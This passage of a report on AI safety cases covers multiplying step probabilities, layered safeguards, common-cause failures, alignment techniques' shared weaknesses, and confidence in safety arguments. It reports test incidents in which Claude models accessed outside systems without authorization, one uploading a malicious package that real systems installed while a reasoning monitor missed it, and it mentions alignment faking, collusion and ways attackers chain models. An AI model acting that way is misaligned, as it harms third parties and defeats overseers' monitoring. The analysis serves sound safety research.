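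Their results also show that looking only for the missing step has limits. No single factor accounted for most of the increase in risk across the scenarios. AI can raise the risk by bringing in more attackers or letting each of them make more attempts, even if the hardest stage of the attack becomes no easier.

An earlier Google DeepMind study, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), illustrates how uneven a model's skills can be across the stages of an attack. It looked for the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or expertise, and used 50 challenges to test them. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, now obsolete, solved 11 of them (22%). Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and attribution, but only about 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. The overall rate doesn't show which stage would hold an attacker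 back. These rates are benchmark scores, so multiplying them wouldn't give the chance of a successful attack.

### Success on long tasks

A chain of required steps might also explain why AI agents do worse on longer tasks. The research organization METR measures a task's length by the time a human takes to do it, and reports the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time, provided it has succeeded so far. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

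P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a day's work 50% of the time completes two days' work 25% of the time.

Ord compared this formula with METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. It fitted about as well as METR's own curve, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. It implies that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time. METR had estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Under the formula, a 99% success rate requires tasks about 1/70 as long as the half-life, and a 99.9% rate requires tasks about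 1/700 as long. Ord called the evidence suggestive and said the formula might not apply to other kinds of task.

Other data fitted less well. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% lengths were four to six times shorter than the 50% lengths, not three times. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had used a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

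P(success) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

s sets the time scale, and k sets how the failure rate changes. A k of 1 gives Ord's original formula, and a k below 1 means failure becomes less likely as the task goes on. Estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

The choice of formula matters a great deal for an inability argument about a long task. Suppose a harmful task is ten times as long as one that an agent completes half the time. If the failure rate is constant, the agent has about a 0.1% chance of completing the harmful task. Under a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6, the chance is about 6%. Neither figure is reliable, because METR's tasks provide little evidence about such extremes, and METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve does.

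Even a good fit wouldn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose an agent gets through each hour of an easy task 90% of the time and each hour of a hard task 30% of the time, and half the tasks of every length are hard. It completes 60% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to drop from 40% in the first hour to 25% in the second, although it is constant within each task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the Weibull curve fitted to METR's data is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays the same or rises during a task.

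Zhao also tested whether the early steps of a task get harder when more work follows them. In four experiments, two openly available models did worse on the same first steps when asked for twice as many steps in total. Much of the difference seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to read. If this holds more widely, multiplying success rates from separate tests of each step would overstate how often a model completes the whole chain alone. But an attacker who breaks a long task into short, separate requests might avoid much of that loss.

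### Weak links in the economy

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that weak links slow the economic benefits of AI but may speed up its risks. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet workers are not 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate and which hypotheses to test. The tasks that machines can't do limit the gains from automating the rest. In Jones's simulations, automation can eventually cause explosive growth, but weak links make the change gradual.

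The risks differ because someone who wants to do harm needs to damage only one link. Jones gives the example of an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering. It couldn't automate the whole economy, but a malicious user might use it to hack the financial system or a virology lab. The O-ring product has the same asymmetry. If ten links each work 99% of the time, perfecting one raises the product by 1%, while reducing it to 10% cuts the product by about 90%.

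This explains why breaking one link does so much damage, but not how hard it is to break one. An attack also has required steps, and an AI that is excellent at software may still fail at steps that involve physical work or secret coordination between people. Jones's argument is therefore most convincing for attacks that consist almost entirely of software work, where AI may be good at every step long before it can do most jobs in the economy.

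### Missing steps, retries and other routes

An inability argument should use the success rate of the best performer available to the attacker at each step, which may not be the model. If a human accomplice can do the tenth step in the earlier example 95% of the time, the attack's chance of success rises from 0.6% to 60% with no change in the model. An attacker can also combine models with different strengths. Suppose one model succeeds 95% of the time at each of the first five steps and 10% at each of the other five, and a second model has the reverse rates. Either model alone would complete the chain less than once in 100,000 attempts, but an attacker who used each for its strong steps would succeed about 60% of the time. A developer who tested only one model in isolation would miss this risk.

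Attackers can also try again. At 0.6% per attempt, a hundred independent attempts give a 47% chance of at least one success. Attempts may be close to independent if success at the difficult step is a matter of luck, but if the model lacks knowledge it needs, every attempt will fail for the same reason. In METR's data, failures often seem to repeat. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were either all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Simple repetition therefore helps less than the 47% figure implies, although an attacker can change the approach between attempts. A failed attempt may also alert the defenders.

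There may be more than one route to the same harm. If an attacker can try five independent routes, each with an 11% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 44%. To show that a model can't help with a harm, a developer has to find a missing step on every practical route, or one missing step that all the routes share.

Success at one step is often evidence about the next. Suppose four out of five attackers are skilled enough to succeed at all ten steps, and the fifth fails at all of them. Each step then has an 80% success rate across all attackers, and so does the whole attack. Multiplying the ten rates as if they were independent would give 11%. The correct calculation multiplies the chances of success at each step given success at the earlier ones, which here are 80% for the first step and 100% for the rest.

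### The multiple-stage fallacy

People who estimate the chance of an event by dividing it into stages often get too low an answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was "Trump's Six Stages of Doom," an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Trump won it the following year. Six independent stages with a 50% chance each would give about 2%, and 50% can seem like a modest guess at every stage.

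Yudkowsky's objection is partly about people's reluctance to give high probabilities. The Arbital article *Multiple stage fallacy* considers the prediction markets of late March 2016, which gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That implied about an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Many people would hesitate to be so confident about each stage, especially if they had read about the dangers of overconfidence. But a forecaster who never goes above 80% for any stage can't give a ten-stage event more than an 11% chance, however likely it is, and the limit falls as stages are added.

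Jeff Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He had used it to estimate the probability that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. He wanted it to work and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up, so he had no motive to add stages. He argued that people have few other ways to estimate something large and uncertain, and that listing the stages makes them think through what has to happen and counters the common tendency to expect plans to go smoothly.

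Multiplying the probabilities is valid as long as each one takes the earlier successes into account. The result can be too low if an analyst underestimates the probabilities, treats related stages as independent, or leaves out other routes to the same outcome. It can be too high if the analyst overestimates the chance of each route. Someone who lists ten independent routes to a disaster and gives each a 10% chance gets a total of 65%. If the true chance of each is 2%, the total should be 18%.

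The two errors have different consequences in a safety case. In an inability argument, a moderate estimate of an attacker's chance at each of ten steps makes the model seem much safer than it is, even though each estimate can look cautious. Murray and colleagues reduced this problem by asking experts for each stage's chance of success given success at the previous one, and by leaving out stages that weren't necessary for an attack. To save the experts time, they also kept the original estimate for any factor that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI, so the experts had no chance to lower those estimates.

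## Safeguards as links and as layers

Once a model can carry out every step of a harmful plan, its safety case depends on safeguards. How well several safeguards work together depends on how good each one is, whether any single one is enough to prevent the harm, and whether they tend to fail at the same time.

### Series and parallel arrangements

Reliability engineers distinguish between two basic arrangements. A series system fails as soon as any of its parts fails, like an electrical circuit in which one broken component stops the current. A parallel system fails only when all of its parts have failed. The parts of a series system are links, and the parts of a parallel system are layers. If Rᵢ is the probability that part i works, the probability that the whole system works is

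Series: R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

Parallel: R = 1 − (1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂) × … × (1 − Rₙ)

The series formula is the O-ring product, which multiplies the parts' chances of working, while the parallel formula multiplies their chances of failing. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from NIST, the US standards agency, states that both formulas assume the parts fail independently. It also covers systems that need some minimum number of their parts to work, such as two out of three. If three independent safeguards each fail 10% of the time, the system fails about 270 times as often in series (27%) as in parallel (0.1%).

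| Safeguards that must work | Chance that the system fails |
|---|---|
| At least one of the three | 0.1% |
| At least two of the three | 2.8% |
| All three | 27% |

A weakest-link rule gives the wrong answer for layers. Suppose three independent layers fail 1%, 10% and 50% of the time. All three fail together 0.05% of the time, but a weakest-link rule would score the system by its worst layer, at 0.50. Removing that layer would raise the score to 0.90, even though the system would fail twice as often.

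A cautious estimate of a layered system's reliability is the reliability of its best layer. The layers can't all fail together more often than the best one fails, so the system in this example fails at most 1% of the time, even if the failures overlap completely. Unlike with links, reducing a layer's failure rate by a fixed amount helps most if that layer is already the best.

### Which arrangement a safeguard belongs to

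To classify a safeguard, a developer can suppose that it fails while all the others work as intended. The safeguard is a link if the harm would then occur, and a layer if something else would still stop the harm. The classification can differ for each harm and each way of causing it.

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) covers five practices: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, further training that shapes the model's behavior, monitoring, access control, and evaluation before release. The first four are layers of protection when a member of the public tries to get a model's help with a biological weapon. The model may lack the knowledge because of the filtering, or refuse because of its later training. A monitor may catch the request, or the company may never have given that person access to the model.

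If someone steals the model's weights, the company's monitoring and access controls don't apply to the stolen copy, so both layers depend on the security of the weights. Evaluation informs the choice of other safeguards rather than stopping anyone directly, so a mistaken finding that a model is harmless could lead the developer to leave out several layers at once.

A layer may consist of links. In August 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors training runs. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a small unit of text) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These can alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. Monitoring stops an incident only if the detectors, the investigators, the alert and the staff all succeed before the harm is done. If each succeeded 95% of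 the time, independently of the others, monitoring would succeed about 81% of the time.

Adding a layer can also create a new weakness. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any software that could be compromised while processing a model's outputs, which presumably includes some monitors. Such a monitor adds a layer against misuse but could also give an attacker a way in.

### Common causes

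Suppose a single fault disables all three safeguards 2% of the time, and each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall. Each must then fail about 8.2% of the time when the fault is absent. The probability that all three fail together is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205

This is about 2%, or twenty times the figure for independent failures. Testing the safeguards separately wouldn't reveal the difference, because each one fails 10% of the time in both cases.

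Adding a fourth layer that the same fault disables hardly helps, because joint failure can't fall below 2%, however reliable the layer is otherwise. One that fails half the time, but for unrelated reasons, would cut joint failure to 1%. When the safeguards are links, so that all three must work, overlapping failures help slightly, as they did for profile B. The system fails 24% of the time, compared with 27% if the failures were independent.

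Engineers often describe such dependence with the beta-factor model, in which beta is the share of each part's failures that come from a common cause. In this example, beta is 20%. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat call it the de facto model because the safety standard IEC 61508 considers it. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) defines a software common-cause failure by a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, which exposes several components to that cause. For example, two AI monitors built from the same base model might share a blind spot. The developer could reduce the risk by correcting the blind spot or building one monitor from a different model.

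### An experiment with 27 programs

Safeguards built by different people do not necessarily fail independently. Software engineers once assumed they would in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system acts on the majority's answer. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310 airliner, and the Swedish railways used two to control signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed.

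*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and each got a different set so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

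The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the rest succeeded in more than 99% of cases. If the programs had failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson observed, two or more would have failed together in about 127 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

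In their data on pairs of programs, one Virginia program failed in 323 cases. One of the Irvine programs failed in all 323 of those, although it failed in less than 0.1% of cases overall. The least reliable of the 27 programs failed in almost 1% of all cases, but in only 36 of the 323. It would therefore have been a much better backup for the Virginia program than the Irvine program, which was ten times as reliable.

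About half the faults appeared in more than one program. Copying between classmates is an unlikely explanation, because every shared fault the researchers had analyzed involved programs from both universities. Some of the shared faults were mistakes in geometry. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, for example, more than one programmer considered only one of the two ways this could happen. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also shared several faults with others.

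The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson counted a program as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong. Two programs could therefore fail on the same case with different wrong answers, which is less dangerous in a voting system than agreeing on one wrong answer. They concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Some supporters of the method disputed their work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

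People are trying N-version programming again because language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Versions written by one model may well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students.

### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider whether techniques for aligning AI models would fail under the same conditions. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if they were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together. To find out where real techniques fall between these extremes, Dung and Mai analyze seven:

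- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces or supplements those ratings with an AI's, based on written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalization uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
- Debate trains AI systems to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
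- Iterated amplification has a person divide a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains those AIs to match what the person and the AIs achieved together.
- Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions, but not pursue goals.

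They then consider seven failure modes, which they define as conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Their summary table gives these results:

| Condition | Vulnerable techniques | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't or can't pay the technique's cost in money or performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
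| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
| AI systems collude with each other | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, causes broad misbehavior | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
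| Models generalize from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

The three cheapest techniques to adopt share most of their weaknesses. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization are vulnerable to the same six conditions, and RLHF to five of them. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the training process all three rely on. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the conditions, but they cost so much that competing companies may not use them.

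Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Both are clearly vulnerable to only one condition in the table, dangerous generalization, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. They also argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. The Virginia program and its two possible backups illustrate why.

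The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. They identify failure conditions but don't estimate how likely each condition is, or how often two techniques would fail together if it occurred. For example, two techniques might both be vulnerable to deception but fail with different models. The individual judgments are also uncertain. In their table, Dung and Mai classify iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. Cost differs from the other six conditions because it may stop developers from adopting a technique but doesn't make the technique fail once adopted.

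A developer also couldn't simply combine all seven techniques. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalization and representation engineering are largely compatible, but debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, and Scientist AI needs a new architecture. Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring and other measures that limit the harm from a misaligned model, so their table can't show whether alignment and monitoring would fail together.

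### Four incidents during outside tests

Some evidence on that question comes from four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic published an assessment of the incidents in September 2026. The tests asked a model to retrieve secret information from a fictional target, and the prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but the test environments were connected to the internet by mistake. The same outside partner had built all four tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), which covered the first three incidents, named the partner as Irregular. According to Anthropic's first report, neither company had known about the misconfiguration.

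The four incidents involved four models and seven test runs. One kind of mistake at one partner exposed all seven runs, so they are not independent failures of isolation. Anthropic had also switched off the cyber safeguards that its released models have, as is standard in such tests. Once the isolation failed, little remained to prevent harm except the models' own alignment.

The misconfiguration may have weakened that layer too, because it made the statement in the prompt false. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. It uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The false statement doesn't fully explain this behavior, because when Anthropic reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only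 when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the same model took unauthorized actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

Anthropic later checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors reliably detected the behavior, and the cyber classifiers of another model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents. But a new monitor that examines a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the biased reasoning that contributed to the alignment failure also led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

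Anthropic also built a simulated version of the misconfigured test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. These rates are much more useful for judging layers than the rate of misbehavior in ordinary use, because they estimate how often alignment fails when isolation has failed. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to real systems because, before taking harmful actions, the models said, this time correctly, that the environment was simulated.

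The incidents were also hard to find. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. A later search of about 481 million found all four and no others of similar or greater severity.

### A rule against single compromises

If one wrong setting can connect a model to the internet, that setting is a link. OpenAI tried to remove such links from its research environments after several of its own models had accessed Hugging Face's systems during testing. It designed new network controls so that compromising one computing job or supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

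The benefit of such a rule grows with the number of parts. Suppose a company runs 50 services, each with an independent 1% chance of compromise in a year. If any one compromise opens the network, the chance of this is 39%. If each service also has a separate barrier that fails 10% of the time, the chance falls to about 5%.

A rule that counts compromises doesn't necessarily protect against common causes. Two barriers that run the same software may share a flaw that lets someone through both. OpenAI partly addressed this by removing shared services that might be vulnerable and by reducing standing privileges, permissions that remain in force when nobody is using them. OpenAI's stated rule also concerns compromises, whereas the fault in the tests of Anthropic's models was a configuration error. OpenAI was still putting its new requirements in place when it announced them, in the same post as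 its pause in training. It has described what the controls should achieve but not how often they succeed.

### Attackers who move to the next weakness

Unlike accidents, attackers adapt when a weakness is repaired. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models a contest in which a defender fixes one weakness and the attacker moves to the next. It gives the example of British banks, which began to require a PIN for card payments. Fraud in shops fell, but criminals turned to foreign cash machines and to purchases that didn't require the physical card.

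In the model, a defender protects an asset against 25 threats, each of which has its own defense. The defender knows what each defense costs but, unlike the attacker, is uncertain what each attack would cost the attacker. In every round, the defender chooses which threats to block, and the attacker uses the cheapest one left open if it is profitable. The defender learns from the attack and can block that threat in the next round. The 25 defenses are links because any open threat is enough for an attack.

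Böhme and Moore compare a defender who must choose all the defenses at the start with one who can add more later.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defenses if chosen once | Rounds with an attack | Initial defenses if more can follow | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

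At an uncertainty of 1, a defender who can add defenses later starts with fewer and suffers more attacks than one with only one chance, but gets a 53% return on security spending instead of 31%. At higher uncertainty, the defender with only one chance doesn't know where to spend and gives up. Böhme and Moore conclude that it can be rational to let some attacks succeed and use them to find the weak points.

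This conclusion depends on the defender being able to afford the attacks. In the paper's example, a successful attack costs $25,000 and the asset is worth $1 million. The model also counts only the defender's own losses, though the paper acknowledges that the public may bear others. An AI developer might reasonably wait for attacks and then repair the safeguards when the misuse is minor, but not when a single success could cause a catastrophe. Red-teaming, in which testers attack the system before criminals can, gives the developer some of the same information without the loss. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model by treating security work during development as a way to reduce the defender's uncertainty and raise the attacker's costs.

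Attackers who adapt are a problem for layers too. They keep the methods that work and drop the rest, so the failure rates a developer measures on ordinary misuse may be much too low. Repeated attempts also raise their chances of success, as they do for an attack with many steps.

### Evidence of independence

A safety case that multiplies the failure rates of its layers needs evidence that the layers fail independently. Without that evidence, the developer can claim only that the system is at least as reliable as its best layer. Three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time could then have a combined failure rate of up to 10%, rather than the 0.1% that multiplying gives. Even the 10% figure requires evidence that each safeguard can stop the harm alone, which the developer can collect by testing each one with the others switched off.

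To claim more, the developer should run the same attacks against all the layers and report how often each layer fails when the others have failed. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the Irvine program failed in less than 0.1% of cases overall, but in 100% of the cases where the Virginia program failed.

Joint failures are rare, so small tests often miss them. If Knight and Leveson had run all 27 programs on only 200 shared cases, they would have had about a 78% chance of seeing no joint failure. A developer needs about 3,000 representative attempts without a joint failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, and about 3 million to be equally confident that it is below one in a million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at very high reliability, experiments can't justify the assumption that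 separately written programs fail independently. They also find the subjective arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it.

Tests should therefore come with a search for common causes of failure. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for ways in which several parts could fail together and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make their backups different. For an AI system, this means listing what the layers share, such as a base model, training data, a supplier, login credentials or an assumption about the environment, and working out what would happen if each failed. The developer can then disable one layer and check whether the others still work, as Anthropic did in simulation after its incidents.

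The search for common causes has to be thorough, because even a rare one matters when the claimed failure rate is low. If three layers each fail 10% of the time and a common cause accounts for 1% of each layer's failures, all three fail together about 0.2% of the time, twice as often as they would if their failures were independent.

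## How doubt adds up through a safety argument

A developer may calculate that three safeguards will fail together only 0.1% of the time and still be wrong about the danger, because someone misread a test or overlooked a fault that the safeguards share. A safety case therefore involves both the chance that the system causes harm and the chance that the argument for its safety is mistaken.

### Risk in the system and doubt about the argument

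Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use a weather forecast to distinguish a claim from confidence in it. Suppose a forecaster predicts sunshine all day tomorrow, and one in twenty such forecasts has turned out wrong. The prediction is the claim, and the forecaster's 95% success rate indicates how much confidence to place in it. The other 5% is residual doubt, the probability that a claim is false after someone has weighed the evidence.

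A reviewer can combine the two uncertainties into one estimate of risk. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give this formula:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

P is the probability that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk of catastrophe if it is correct, and R₂ is the risk if it isn't. Suppose R₁ is 0.1%, R₂ is 5%, and a reviewer is 95% confident in the argument. The overall risk is then about 0.35%, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Reducing R₁ tenfold would lower the total only to 0.26%, while raising confidence in the argument to 99% would lower it to 0.15%. R₂ is the hardest to estimate, because it describes a situation that the developer has failed to understand.

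A developer can sometimes gain confidence by claiming less. For example, few reviewers would be confident that a model poses no cyber risk at all, but they might be much more confident that the chance of damage above a stated amount is less than 1%.

### Adding, multiplying or taking the minimum

Most safety cases divide the top-level claim into sub-claims that must all be true. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which a reviewer's confidence in three sub-claims is 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The reviewer can use these figures to calculate confidence in the top-level claim in three simple ways.

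| Method | Calculation | Confidence in the top-level claim | Assumption about dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the doubts | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 0.55 | None |
| Multiply the confidences | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.61 | Sub-claims are independent |
| Take the least certain claim | Minimum of the three | 0.80 | Doubts overlap completely |

Adding the doubts gives the lowest confidence consistent with the three figures. The chance that at least one sub-claim is false is at most the sum of the separate chances, and it equals the sum only if no two sub-claims can be false together. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both this method and multiplication, but only multiplication needs it.

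For any set of links, confidence in the whole argument can be no higher than confidence in the weakest link. Here it therefore lies between 0.55 and 0.80, and tends to be nearer 0.80 if the sub-claims rely on the same data.

A reviewer who knows how the sub-claims depend on each other can do better than any of these methods. If the first has a 0.90 chance of being true, the second has a 0.89 chance when the first is true, and the third has a 0.95 chance when both others are true, then the chance that all three are true is 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95, or about 0.76.

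### A seven-part fragment of a cyber case

Barrett and colleagues applied the first two methods to a fragment of a safety case for cyber misuse. The case is an inability argument, but evaluators can't test whether a model could help with kinds of attack nobody has thought of yet. The developer therefore also promises to respond quickly, and the fragment's main claim is that the company can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days.

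Three sub-claims support this: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and the company takes the model offline within one more day. Each depends on evidence and on a side-claim, an assumption that connects the evidence to the conclusion. For example, a successful shutdown drill is good evidence only if the drill resembles a real emergency. A seventh part, also a side-claim, is that the three activities follow one another without delay.

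Barrett and colleagues made up the following figures to illustrate the calculation.

| Sub-claim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revision within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Shutdown within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

Multiplying the three products together, and then by 0.8 for the assumption of no delay, gives 17% confidence in the main claim. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts method gives a negative number, which Barrett and colleagues round up to zero.

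They then calculated how much confidence each part would need for the fragment as a whole to reach 95%. If all seven parts have the same confidence, p, the two methods give

Sum of doubts: 7p − 6 = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9929

Product: p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927

Each part therefore needs about 99.3% confidence under either method. The methods agree closely because two small, independent doubts rarely both come true. Barrett and colleagues think it would be very hard to justify that much confidence in a prediction such as whether executives would switch off a profitable model. A complete safety case has many more parts than this fragment, and 95% may be too low for the most serious harms.

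The calculation is stricter than the seven-day claim requires, however, because the product is an estimate of the chance that every step meets its own deadline. If detection took two days and revision took three, one sub-claim would be false, but the company could still take the model offline in time. The chance that the whole response takes less than a week can therefore be well above the product. A developer could estimate that chance more directly by rehearsing the entire response and timing it.

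### Probabilities from a panel of language models

To estimate the probabilities at the bottom of the argument, Barrett and colleagues propose a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. They used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in place of human experts and assigned them 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist. The panel answered each question for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to panelists whose answers changed less between rounds.

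The researchers first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened, although the humans had more recent information.

They then asked the panel about eight possible objections to the cyber safety case. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the objection that developers have incentives not to shut a model down. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models might scheme to get around fine-tuning. When the researchers repeated the process ten times, the estimates for each objection had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points.

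This consistency makes the estimates reproducible but not necessarily accurate. Fifty instances of one model are likely to share its mistakes, whatever roles they play. The panel also gave less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters, which may have helped its calibration on ordinary questions. In a safety case this is a drawback, because the calculation above requires distinguishing 99.3% from 97%. A test on 100 questions provides little evidence of accuracy in that range. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to rely on human experts for now, perhaps with help from language models.

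### Which doubts to resolve first

A specific reason to doubt part of a safety case is called a defeater. Barrett and colleagues recommend starting with any defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, then those that would force the largest changes to the system or the case. They rank the rest with a score, shown here with equal weights:

Score = (probability that the defeater is right + gain in confidence from refuting it) / effort

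They compare two defeaters in the seven-day fragment. One is that new kinds of attack have sometimes gone undetected for weeks. The other is that executives under pressure to keep the model online may ignore the shutdown procedure.

| Defeater | Probability | Gain | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks go undetected | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Executives ignore the procedure | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

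Under the product method, refuting the detection defeater would raise confidence in the fragment from 17% to 25%, while refuting the other would raise it to 20%. The developer should therefore investigate detection first. The inputs to this calculation are also hypothetical.

Because the formula adds its terms, a defeater with a probability of 0.85 and an effort of 0.6 would score 1.42 and go to the top of the list even if resolving it made no difference to the main claim. Multiplying the probability by the gain would give that defeater a score of zero and leave the other two in the same order. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the gains are much smaller than the probabilities, and advise teams to check how much the choice of weights affects the ranking.

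### Why a more thorough case scores lower

Under both methods, each added claim that carries any doubt lowers the result. If every part deserves 99.3% confidence, a case with seven parts scores 95%, but one with 70 parts scores 61% by multiplying the confidences and 51% by adding the doubts. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer who examines a system more thoroughly and writes down more assumptions tends to get a lower score.

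For example, Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the seven-day example without assuming that there are no delays between steps. They got 21.8% instead of 17%, although the company's response would be no faster in their version.

The best reply is that an unstated assumption carries doubt too. The seven-day claim depends on there being no long delays, whether or not the developer says so. Leaving the assumption out amounts to giving it 100% confidence, so the shorter case's higher score is not justified. Bloomfield and Rushby's own method can account for this doubt by letting a reviewer reduce the result if the sub-claims don't fully establish the conclusion. They also recommend stating side-claims explicitly, because these are often the main source of doubt.

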